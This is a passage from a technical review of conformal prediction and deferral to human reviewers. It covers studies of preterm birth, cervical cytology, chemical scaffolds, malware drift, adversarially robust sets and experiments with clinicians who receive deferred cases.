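A study of preterm birth shows that a valid error rate can have little practical value. Adetunji (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, used recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Earlier studies had reported excellent predictions from such recordings, but Adetunji suspected that many of these studies had cut each recording into segments and put segments from the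 same woman in both the training and the test data.

When Adetunji kept each recording on one side of the split, the model ranked a preterm pregnancy above a full-term one 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet at ε = 0.10, the conformal sets contained the true outcome in 89.7% of cases, just below the 90% target.

The sets achieved this mostly by including both outcomes, which happened in 72.7% of cases. Only 62.4% of the remaining single labels were correct, so the accepted error rate was 37.6%, nearly four times ε. Always predicting a full-term birth would have been right 87% of the time. This is a better baseline than the one in Adetunji's results table, which gives the accuracy as 4.9 times the share of preterm births.

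These figures are close to what an uninformative model would produce. With class-conditional calibration at ε = 0.10, such a model drops each label in 10% of cases, whether or not it is true. It would defer 80% of cases and be right in half of the rest.

The study also reports only overall coverage, although its method is meant to limit errors for each outcome. Fitting the model, correcting its probabilities and calibrating the prediction sets each required separate records from each training set. If these parts were equal, at most a dozen preterm births were available for calibration, barely above the minimum of nine for ε = 0.10. Adetunji acknowledges that the cut-off for preterm births may be unreliable.

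In *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same ε with an informative model on heart disease data from 297 patients, 60 of them in the test set. They split the remaining data into training and calibration parts 15 times and kept a label if most of the resulting predictors kept it. The combined predictor deferred 19 of the 60 patients, and two of its 41 single labels were wrong, for an accepted error rate of 4.9%.

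Lin and colleagues also measured how often each patient's sets were ambiguous across the 15 splits. Nine patients with heart disease had a low predicted risk. Seven of them were among the 12 patients with low predicted risk and ambiguous sets, and two were among the 28 with low predicted risk and clear sets. If those 12 had been deferred to a doctor, the doctor would have had a chance to find most of the missed cases, though the numbers are very small.

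### When experts disagree about the label

The error rate of a conformal classifier also depends on who supplied the labels. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) compared prediction sets with the separate opinions of four experts. The data were small image tiles from Pap smears taken at a rural hospital in Kenya, divided into four classes: negative, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact. The test set had 438 tiles from 25 slides. The experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

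Hagos and colleagues tested three neural networks with three kinds of conformal set. The simplest uses one minus the model's probability as its score. Adaptive sets add up the probabilities from the likeliest label downwards until the total reaches a cut-off, and regularised adaptive sets also penalise long lists. Measured against the experts' majority label, the error rates across the three networks were:

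| ε | One minus probability | Adaptive | Regularised adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7–11% | 4–6% | 2–3% |
| 0.10 | 14–19% | 6–9% | 6–8% |
| 0.15 | 21–25% | 8–11% | 8–11% |
| 0.20 | 29–32% | 11–14% | 7–11% |

The simplest method's error rate exceeded ε at every significance level with every network, but Hagos and colleagues conclude that the methods reliably cover the true class. Differences in labelling may explain the excess errors. Six experts labelled the slides, but some reviewed only a small part of them, and the test slides were those that a chosen group of four had completed, so the calibration and test labels came from different mixtures of experts. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 25 test slides.

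The adaptive methods' error rates mostly stayed below ε, probably because of a built-in margin. Hagos and colleagues define the prediction sets to include the label that takes the total probability past the cut-off, which the guarantee doesn't require. This extra label may have hidden the same mismatch between calibration and test data.

The main comparison was between each tile's prediction set and the full list of labels that the four experts gave it. The two matched exactly for only about a third of tiles. Hagos and colleagues warn that users may treat every label in a set as a serious possibility, even though many are labels that no expert chose.

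The warning is useful, but conformal prediction is designed to include one label in the set, not to reproduce a list of opinions. A lower ε adds labels even when the experts are unanimous. For deferral, it matters more whether sets grow when experts disagree. The number of labels in the set equalled the number of different expert labels for 93% of tiles with the best combination of network and method, but for only 58% with the worst. Even in the best case, the labels themselves matched for only 29% of tiles, so at least 64% of tiles had a set of the right size with the wrong labels.

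Olsson and colleagues made a similar comparison for prostate cancer grading, using 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded. They found that the prediction sets covered 65% and 83% of the individual votes at ε = 0.33 and 0.20, and took this as evidence that the model's uncertainty resembles that of the pathologists. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the classifier was calibrated on one pathologist's grades. If the others graded much as he did, the sets would cover about 67% and 80% of their votes even if set size were unrelated to disagreement.

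### How clinical papers choose the level

None of these studies derived ε by weighing the harm of errors against the effort of reviews. Olsson and colleagues took ε = 0.33 for grading from a convention that a consensus grade requires agreement from two-thirds of an expert panel. But the share of experts who must agree on a grade doesn't determine what error rate patients should accept. They also set ε to 0.15 for the mildest grade, which the model recognised best, and kept 0.33 for the others, so the model's performance determined how much error patients with each grade would face.

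Hagos and colleagues tried four significance levels and chose 0.05 for their later analyses because it gave the highest coverage. The lowest level always gives the highest coverage, so 0.01 would have been better by that criterion. Adetunji used 0.10 without giving a reason, and Lin and colleagues used 0.10 as their main level.

The multiple sclerosis data illustrate how ε could be chosen by weighing the harm of wrong labels against the burden of extra reviews. Lowering ε from 0.07 to 0.05 required two extra reviews for each wrong label removed, and lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 required 3.4. If neurologists judge the deferred visits correctly, ε = 0.01 is the best of the three levels whenever avoiding a wrong label is worth more than 3.4 reviews. Avoiding a mistake that could keep a patient on an ineffective drug for years is easily worth more than that.

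Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues found the peak at 0.07 on the same test visits they used to report the results. With 28,323 visits, this probably changed the figures little, but in a study with 60 test patients it could make a significance level look much better than it is.

### Limits of stored cases

Researchers often clean stored data in ways that a clinic can't. For patients who stayed in the relapsing stage, Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues removed all visits in the last two years of the record, because an undiagnosed change might already have begun. This makes the test labels more reliable, but a doctor using the classifier is always assessing a current visit, which is just as uncertain as the visits the study removed. Hagos and colleagues kept only tiles that at least two experts agreed on. This removed 1,206 of 7,119 tiles, probably including many that a classifier should defer.

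Random splits also make changes over time hard to detect. The Swedish registry covers 1972 to 2022, and the calibration and test patients came from the same period. Researchers could check for such changes by calibrating on earlier years and testing on later ones.

A retrospective study can count deferred cases, but it has to assume what happens to them. Olsson and colleagues assumed that pathologists would judge the deferred biopsies with expert accuracy, and estimated that the model and pathologists together would score 99.9% at separating cancers from benign biopsies, compared with 99.7% for the model alone. Only experiments with people can test whether pathologists are that accurate on the hardest fifth of the cases.

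Stored records also can't show how a classifier would change care. The doctors in the Swedish registry chose treatments without seeing its labels. If they had switched drugs whenever it predicted the progressive stage, the records of later visits would have been different, and the old calibration scores might no longer have applied. Adetunji calls for prospective studies at several hospitals that track calibration over time, the consequences of referral, and the health of mothers and newborns.

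## Tests on shifted and adversarial data

Most retrospective studies calibrate and test on cases from the same source. When new cases come from a different source, as with the second biopsy scanner, the rank argument no longer applies and the error rate is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below ε. The error rate tends to exceed ε by the largest factor at the low significance levels people use.

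### Why the low end is fragile

With 1,000 calibration cases and ε = 0.01, the cut-off is the tenth-largest calibration score. The ten highest-scoring cases therefore represent all the hard cases the classifier will meet. If new cases are hard in a way that none of those ten were, the cut-off doesn't reflect that difficulty.

Suppose 2% of new cases come from a source the model has never seen, and it gives each of them a wrong label with near certainty. The other 98% are like the calibration data. The error rate is then 0.98ε + 0.02:

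| ε | Error rate after the shift | Multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 21 |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 11.8% | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 51.0% | 1.02 |

The shift adds at most two percentage points at any level, which is negligible at ε = 0.50 but triples the error rate at ε = 0.01. Lowering ε doesn't solve the problem, because the error rate can't fall below 2%. A check of 50 new labelled cases would also have a 36% chance of including no shifted ones.

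The accepted error rate worsens more, because the classifier gives each shifted case a single label and so accepts it. In the earlier example at ε = 0.01, it accepted 150 of 1,000 cases and got 10 of those wrong. If 20 of the 1,000 cases are shifted, it accepts about 167 and gets about 30 wrong, so the accepted error rate rises from 6.7% to 18%.

Milder shifts also increase the error rate most, relative to the significance level ε, when ε is low. Suppose the score is the negative logarithm of the model's probability, the calibration scores follow an exponential distribution, and every new score is 25% larger. The error rate becomes ε^0.8, which is 57% at ε = 0.50, 16% at ε = 0.10 and 2.5% at ε = 0.01.

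If the user knows how far the data have moved, the average error rate has a general upper limit. The total-variation distance between two populations is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. If the new population is at distance d from the old one, the average error rate is at most ε + d. In the first example d is at most 0.02, so the limit is 3%, almost exactly the error rate in the table. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a weighted version of this limit for drift that the user can't specify exactly. But such a limit helps at ε = 0.01 only if d is well below 0.01, and showing that takes a lot of data.

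### Conservatism as a safety margin

A conservative predictor has some room for extra errors, but never more than ε itself. If its error rate on ordinary cases is r, the largest share of confidently wrong cases it can absorb is

(ε − r)/(1 − r).

Averaging two independent predictors gives an error rate of 0.5% at a nominal 5%. If 2% of cases are shifted and the averaged predictor gets them all wrong, its error rate rises to 2.5%. It would take a 4.5% share of such cases to reach the limit. At a nominal 1%, its ordinary error rate is only 0.02%, but the same 2% shift raises the rate to 2.02%, about twice the limit. Even a predictor that made no errors on ordinary cases would exceed the 1% limit under this shift. An inductive predictor with 1,000 calibration cases has almost no margin between its ordinary error rate and the limit at either level.

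The margin from averaging could also disappear on unfamiliar inputs, when the user needs it, because models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

Choosing a lower ε adds a margin more predictably but leads to more deferrals. It works against shifts that make all cases somewhat harder. In the example with 25% larger scores, a nominal level of 0.3% would keep the real error rate at 1%. But the user would have to guess the size of the shift in advance, and no choice of ε would catch the confident errors in the first example.

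### Familiar and new chemical scaffolds

Drug discovery relies on predictions for compounds unlike those already tested. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, isolated the effect of the calibration data in this setting. They grouped molecules by scaffold, the core structure left after removing side chains, and tested only on molecules whose scaffolds occurred once in the dataset. They kept the model and the pool of test molecules the same and changed only the calibration set, which contained either held-out molecules with familiar scaffolds or molecules with new ones.

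One dataset was BBBP, from the virtual-screening study. The other measured lipophilicity, or how readily a compound dissolves in fat, where the output is a range of values instead of a set of labels. At ε = 0.10, the average error rates over 18 repetitions were:

| Data | Random split, no shift | Calibrated on familiar scaffolds | Calibrated on new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | 9.5% | 15.9% | 9.6% |
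| BBBP, all compounds | 7.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| BBBP, rarer class | 21.3% | 9.1% | 13.4% |

On the lipophilicity data, the classifier missed the 10% target only when the calibration molecules had familiar scaffolds. The model is more accurate on such molecules, so their scores set the cut-off too low for molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds.

On BBBP, the overall error rate stayed below the target throughout, partly because the researchers put the most likely label into any set that would otherwise be empty. Without that rule, the error rates were 9.4%, 5.5% and 9.9%. The new-scaffold compounds were also easier for the model to classify, and fewer of them belonged to the rarer class (18%, against 24% in the random split). The shift happened to make errors less likely, but a user couldn't have known that without labels. The rarer class's error rate exceeded the target even without a shift, as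 expected when both classes share a cut-off.

A smaller set of runs varied ε on the lipophilicity data. With familiar scaffolds for calibration, the error rate was 26.4% at ε = 0.20, 16.4% at ε = 0.10 and 9.5% at ε = 0.05. The ratio of the error rate to ε rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as ε fell. The study didn't test values of ε below 0.05, although 441 calibration molecules would have allowed values down to about 0.0023.

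Conformal selection, which is meant to limit the share of false hits among the compounds it picks, failed in the same way. With the limit set at 10%, the share was 29.8% after calibration on familiar scaffolds and 13.9% after calibration on new ones. The 13.9% is consistent with the limit, since its confidence interval runs from 0% to 31%, but the procedure picked no compounds in two-thirds of the runs calibrated on new scaffolds.

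#### What the deferred molecules had in common

Srivastava and Kassetty found that a molecule's uncertainty was more closely related to local label variance, meaning how much the labels of its ten most similar training molecules differed, than to its novelty. The rank correlations with label variance were 0.31 on lipophilicity and 0.53 on BBBP, compared with 0.18 and 0.16 for novelty. After adjusting for label variance, the correlations with novelty fell to 0.07 and 0.05. A classifier that defers uncertain molecules may therefore fail to defer unfamiliar ones.

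The deferred molecules were therefore mostly in regions where similar compounds behave differently. This was reasonable on BBBP, where errors were concentrated in the same regions. On lipophilicity, errors were more closely related to novelty, so the uncertainty measure gave novelty too little weight. The two factors are hard to separate completely, because a novel molecule's neighbours are less similar to it and their labels naturally vary more.

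Recalibration on new scaffolds would not have changed this, because it widens every lipophilicity range by the same amount and leaves the ranking of molecules by uncertainty unchanged. It can correct the stated error rate, but finding unfamiliar molecules requires a different score.

### Rejecting malware as programs change

A malware detector becomes less accurate as authors rewrite their programs. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, used conformal p-values to notice this before the detector starts making consistently poor decisions. Transcend doesn't build prediction sets. It works in three steps:

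1. The detector labels a program as usual.
2. Transcend computes a p-value for that label alone, using calibration programs of the same class.
3. If the p-value is below a threshold for that class, Transcend rejects the label and the program goes to an analyst.

Transcend sets its thresholds by searching for the values that give the best results on labelled calibration data. These thresholds are not significance levels, so Transcend uses p-values to rank predictions and does not guarantee an error rate.

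In one test, the detector was trained on Android apps from 2010–2012 and then classified 9,000 apps from a collection that extended to 2014. Half were malicious, and the detector found only 36% of those. Transcend rejected 2,627 apps, including 2,386 malicious ones that the detector would have missed. The error rate was 32% on all 9,000 apps and 8% on those that Transcend did not reject.

Barbero and colleagues point out that this test joined two separately collected datasets, which may have made the changed apps unusually easy to spot. Their successor, Transcendent, faced a more natural test, with 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on the first year and tested on the other four, month by month. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. The averages over 48 months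 were:

| Version | F1, no rejection | F1, accepted apps | F1, accepted apps with probability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal, ten folds | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The workload was less predictable. Barbero and colleagues set the thresholds to reject fewer than 15% of apps, or about 20 a day, but rejections rose every year and averaged 26 a day.

The apps that the inductive version rejected had an F1 of zero, so the detector would have caught none of the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified every rejected app, but this doesn't follow, because F1 doesn't count harmless apps that are labelled correctly. Analysts may have received many such apps.

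The same study tried a method that relies directly on the conformal guarantee, accepting as many predictions as possible while limiting the expected number of errors. F1 was similar for accepted and rejected apps, so the method failed to separate good predictions from bad ones. The comparison isn't exact, since that method used a different model and score, but the result is expected when exchangeability fails.

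#### A retest on newer apps

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested four versions of Transcendent on apps from 2021 to 2024. Every detector received 400 newly labelled apps a month for retraining, and the rejection thresholds were set to target 400 rejections a month.

Rejection raised F1 among accepted apps by 6 to 7 percentage points with all four versions, more than with any other of the 16 confidence measures in the study. Nine of the others lowered F1. The best F1 after rejection was still only 45%.

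The conformal measures were no better than a neural network's own confidence at ranking errors over time. Herzog and colleagues calculated how often a wrong prediction received a higher uncertainty than a right one (50% would be chance). Between the first six months and the last six, this rate fell from 71% to 61% for the network with cross-conformal p-values, and from 72% to 65% for the network's own confidence.

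Among the 10% of apps with the highest conformal p-values, whose predictions looked safest, 3.4% of the predicted labels were wrong. A security team that deferred the other 90% would still have had an error rate above 1% on the apps it accepted.

The retest used a quota instead of Transcendent's threshold search on labelled data, so it evaluates the p-values more than the complete system. The decline over time was also much weaker or absent on three older datasets.

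### Deliberate changes to the input

An attacker can completely change a model's output by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. To attack a conformal classifier, the attacker looks for a change that pushes the true label's score above the cut-off. The altered image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so the error rate can rise far above ε. An attack can affect every case, unlike the shift in the first example.

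Robust conformal methods assume that an attacker can move an input by at most a distance r. For each label, they calculate the lowest score of any input within r of the one they receive, and keep the label if that score does not exceed the cut-off. The original input is within r of the altered one, so if the ordinary procedure would have kept the true label for the original, the robust one keeps it for the altered version. The error probability is therefore still at most ε.

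The methods differ in how they bound the change in the score:

| Approach | How it bounds the change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with many copies | Combines scores from many noisy copies of the input, which change only slowly as the input moves | Many runs of the model per case |
| Smoothing with one copy | Adds noise once to every input and calibrates at a stricter level | Guarantee averages over the noise |
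| Verification | A solver bounds the network's output for all nearby inputs | Too slow or too loose for large networks |
| Lipschitz bounds | The network's design limits how fast its output can change | Needs a specially built network |

The Lipschitz approach is the easiest to follow. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, raising the cut-off by L × r is enough. With L = 2.5 and r = 0.02, a cut-off of 0.80 becomes 0.85. At a low ε the ordinary cut-off may already be 0.96, and the same increase raises it to 1.01. If the score is one minus a probability, the classifier then keeps every label and defers every case.

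#### How large the sets become

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) compared its Lipschitz method with a smoothing method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At ε = 0.10 and r = 0.02, the smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels for every image, even with 1,024 noisy copies of each. The Lipschitz method returned 111 labels on average and was over 600 times faster. The smoothing method had only 500 images for calibration and testing combined, but the Lipschitz method still averaged 118.5 labels when limited to the same number.

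A set of 111 labels is no more useful than a set of 1,000 to someone who accepts only single labels. The sets were also very conservative, with an error rate of 2.6% on unaltered images when 10% was permitted.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, greatly reduced the computation needed for smoothing. On ImageNet, their one-copy method gave sets of about the same size as an earlier method with 64 to 128 copies. With a large model, it processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while the earlier method needed almost six hours. It also handled attacks at r = 0.25, about ten times the distance in the Lipschitz tests. At the smaller distances, it gave smaller sets than the Lipschitz and verification methods on a ten-class dataset, though a stronger underlying model may explain part of that advantage.

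Their formula shows the cost at low levels. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the user calibrates at the level

ε′ = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Target ε | Limit on the error rate under attack, calibrated at ε | Level to calibrate at (ε′) | Minimum calibration cases |
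|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21.7% | 3.7% | 26 |
| 0.05 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 62 |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 0.24% | 424 |
| 0.001 | 0.48% | 0.017% | about 6,050 |

Protection against attack raises the minimum calibration size from 9 to 26 at ε = 0.10, and from 999 to about 6,050 at ε = 0.001.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the random noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, so the classifier must draw fresh noise for each case. The earlier objection to medical decisions that depend on a random number therefore applies here too.

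#### Measuring the damage instead

A user who can't accept larger prediction sets can keep the ordinary ones and calculate how badly an attack could affect them. Massena and colleagues do this by counting how many separate labelled cases would keep their true label in the prediction set under the worst possible change. Their limit on the error rate holds for all attack distances at once. They also found a mistake in the corresponding guarantee from the first paper on robust conformal prediction, and a later paper had repeated the mistake.

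This calculation also has a floor. With 5,000 labelled cases and 95% confidence, the limit can't go below about 0.24%, even if no attack within reach could cause an error, so it can support a claim of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

All these guarantees require the unaltered inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data, so they do not cover a new scanner or new scaffolds unless the change is smaller than r. Malware authors can also rewrite whole sections of a program, so a limit on the size of numerical changes may not describe what they do.

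### Recalibrating for new data

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new population. This worked on the lipophilicity data with 428 molecules. However, labels for new cases are often scarce, and two other approaches are designed to work without a new calibration set.

Weighted conformal prediction keeps the old calibration cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the new population. If patients over 80 are three times as common at a new hospital, each calibration case from that group counts three times. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the guarantee requires that:

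- the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed;
- every kind of new input could also have occurred in the calibration data;
- the user knows the correct weights.

The method suits a change in the mix of patients, but not malware whose features resemble those of harmless software, because there the relation between inputs and labels has changed. In practice users estimate the weights, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

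At low ε, a large weight on a new case can prevent the classifier from excluding any label, because that weight counts toward the case's own p-value. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group becomes about 21 times as common and the weights of all other cases barely change. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights add up to about 1,000, the smallest possible p-value for a member of that group is 21/1,021, or about 2.1%. At ε = 0.01, the classifier therefore can't exclude any label for these cases and defers them all.

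*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the weighted guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets. The 2026 work on sharp coverage obtains a limit for a single calibration set by running the method at a stricter level. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) extends such limits to a whole interval of levels, which would suit a user interested in all levels below 0.10. It also provides a test of whether only the mix of inputs has changed.

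Online recalibration adjusts the level as results come in. In a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the classifier lowers its working level after each error and raises it slightly after each correct set:

new level = old level + γ × (ε − 1 if the set was wrong, or ε if it was right),

where γ sets the size of the steps. This needs no assumption about how the data change. The long-run error rate approaches ε even if an attacker chooses the cases, but it does so slowly. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.01, the proof guarantees an average error rate within half a percentage point of 1% only after about 40,000 cases.

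The method also needs the true label of every case, including those the classifier accepts. A hospital that sends only deferred cases to a pathologist never learns the true labels of the others. It would also have to review a random sample of accepted cases, and the smaller the sample, the longer it would take to notice a rise in errors.

Herzog and colleagues recalibrated without labels by setting the rejection threshold at the start of each month from the uncertainty scores of the previous six months. This controls only the workload, and only if the next month's scores resemble the earlier ones. The target was 11.7% of apps on average, but rejection rates ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the confidence measure. Even a stable rejection rate would not have shown that the accepted labels were still correct.

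## Experiments with people who receive the deferred cases

Deferring a case reduces errors only if the person who receives it is more likely to be right than the model. This may not hold, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people, reviewers who see only hard cases may tire, and being told that the model deferred may sway their judgement.

### When deferral adds errors

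Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 cases, defers 22% of them, as in the prostate biopsy study, and gives a wrong label to 0.2% of the rest. The total number of errors then depends mainly on the reviewer:

| Reviewer's error rate on deferred cases | Errors in 780 accepted cases | Errors in 220 deferred cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 4.4 | about 6 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 22 | about 24 |

In the biopsy study, the model alone made about 18 errors per 1,000 biopsies. A reviewer with a 2% error rate on the deferred biopsies would cut that to 6, but one with a 10% error rate would raise it to 24. The break-even error rate is about 7%, the share of deferred biopsies that the model would have labelled wrongly. These totals count all errors equally, so a reviewer who raised more false alarms but missed fewer cancers might still be worth using.

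Lowering ε further could increase the total number of errors. It could remove at most the 1.6 errors remaining among the accepted cases, but if it sent another 100 cases to a reviewer with a 2% error rate, that reviewer would add two.

### Showing prediction sets on every case

In most experiments with conformal sets, participants judge every case, with the prediction set as advice. These experiments can show whether the sets help people, but they don't measure how people perform when a classifier defers only the uncertain cases to them.

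Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 members of the public to one of three tasks: identifying an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of a name in a sentence. Participants received no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The researchers chose significance levels of 0.065, 0.085 and 0.021 for the three tasks so that the conformal sets contained the right label about as often as the three-label lists did. On all three tasks, people were most accurate with the conformal sets.

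Some details are less encouraging for deferral. Participants without any help also did worse on the cases with large sets, so cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. The sets helped most when they held a single label, but a classifier that defers would never send those cases to a person. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, while the model's top label was right 67.2%. The model also did better on the name task. These figures cover all cases, so people may still have been more accurate than the model on the uncertain ones.

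In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 categories. Average accuracy was 41% for people without help, 63% for those who saw only the model's top label, 64% for those who saw its top ten labels, and 66% for those who saw conformal sets at ε = 0.05. On easy images, people did at least as well with the single label as with the sets.

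Twelve of each person's 16 images were artificially corrupted, for example with blur or frost. The hard corrupted images are the closest to deferred cases, because the model's top label was right for only one of the 20 in the study:

| Hard corrupted images | Average set size | No help | Top label | Top ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
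| With larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Unaided people did much better than the model on these images, as deferral requires. However, the researchers used the true labels to pick the hard images, which a deployed classifier can't do. On the images with larger sets, people did no better with the conformal sets than alone, although nine of the ten sets contained the right label. Showing the model's top label made people less accurate in both groups, so reviewers may do better without it.

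#### Set size and the choice of ε

Lower accuracy usually accompanies larger sets, but set size may not be the cause. On hard uncorrupted images, Zhang and colleagues' participants were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. The two groups contained different images, and those with larger sets may have been harder to recognise. Cresswell and colleagues varied the set size on the same emotion task. When the average rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

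Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested the effect of ε directly in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about distorted photographs in 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. The calibration set held only 120 images, so there were at most 120 different conformal predictors to compare, and they collected answers for every prediction set these could produce.

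Some participants had to choose a label from the prediction set, while others could also answer "Other" and pick any label. The restricted group was more accurate at all the competitive values of ε. This is surprising, because participants restricted to a non-empty set without the true label must answer wrongly. Those with a free choice can avoid this error only if they recognise that the set is wrong.

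Under forced choice, a high ε rules out the right answer too often, and a low ε leaves people with long lists. The most accurate level lies between the two and depends on the people as well as the model. To find it quickly, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. One answer then provides information about many levels. The method maximises average accuracy, which may not suit a hospital. At ε = 0.05, forced choice could leave a doctor unable to give the right answer in up to 5% of cases.

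*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a method for limiting how often a prediction set leads a person to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. In data from two earlier human studies, reducing this harm also reduced average accuracy.

People can suffer the same harm when they are free to ignore the set. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) had 50 people estimate the number of shapes in a briefly shown image, over 1,000 trials. Each person guessed a range of three numbers, saw an AI system's prediction set and could then revise the guess. With one version of the system, people whose first range contained the right answer dropped it in 35.3% of trials when the AI's set omitted it, compared with 5.1%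 when the set included it. Part of this gap may come from the images, since the AI probably omitted the right answer more often when the shapes were hard to count.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Two experiments are closer to real deferral, although neither used a conformal rule. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. On a balanced set of photographs, the model was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. Always choosing whichever was right would have been right 99.4% of the time, so good deferral could have removed most of the errors.

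Each participant then judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred. Depending on the photograph, the participant saw the model's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both or neither. People did significantly better when they saw only the deferral message. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right about only half of them, which made its predictions of little use. Still, the result supports using two-label conformal sets, which show a reviewer that a case is uncertain without revealing which label the model scored higher.

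The most relevant clinical evidence comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all the model's predictions or to see "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. For the conditions with such predictions, the results were:

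| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed about 11 percentage points above theirs. Deferral studies that add up the model's accepted labels and people's unaided answers would not detect this change. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean the disease was absent. Clinicians could also see predictions for the patient's other possible conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the deferred one. A classifier that makes one decision per case would not cause this distraction.

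The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness could have increased missed treatments later in both groups. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Clinicians who saw the deferral message gave far fewer unneeded treatments than the other group, but they did not miss fewer needed ones.

Experience with clinical decision tools may matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. Training may not be enough to prevent such effects. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites Qazi and colleagues, who found that biased or overconfident AI output reduced clinicians' accuracy even after training in AI literacy.

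The study tests how clinicians respond to deferral, not how well a real rule chooses which cases to defer. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. In the biopsy study, by contrast, the model would have labelled about 93% of the deferred cases correctly. Reviewers who receive mostly such cases might learn to expect that nothing is wrong. The clinicians' survey took only about 20 minutes, which is too short to show how reviewers perform after months of difficult cases.

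Some systems prevent the reviewer from correcting certain errors. In a preliminary test in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), a physician reviews only the findings that a conformal method marks as present and can't reopen those it marks as absent. The test allows the method to miss up to 45% of true findings.

### Learning to defer

A deferral rule based on ε does not depend on who will receive the case. Learning to defer trains the rule on people's errors as well as the model's. Each training example must include the true label and a person's answer. The model can output a label or "defer". The training loss penalizes the model when it outputs a wrong label, and when it defers and the person's answer is wrong.

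If both kinds of error cost the same, the best rule is to defer whenever

P(person is right | case) > P(model's top label is right | case).

For example, suppose the model's top label has a 90% chance of being right in one case and 60% in another, while the reviewer's chances are 99% and 55%. The learned rule defers the first case and answers the second. A two-class conformal classifier that keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15 instead gives a single label for the first case and defers the second, where the reviewer is more likely than the model to be wrong.

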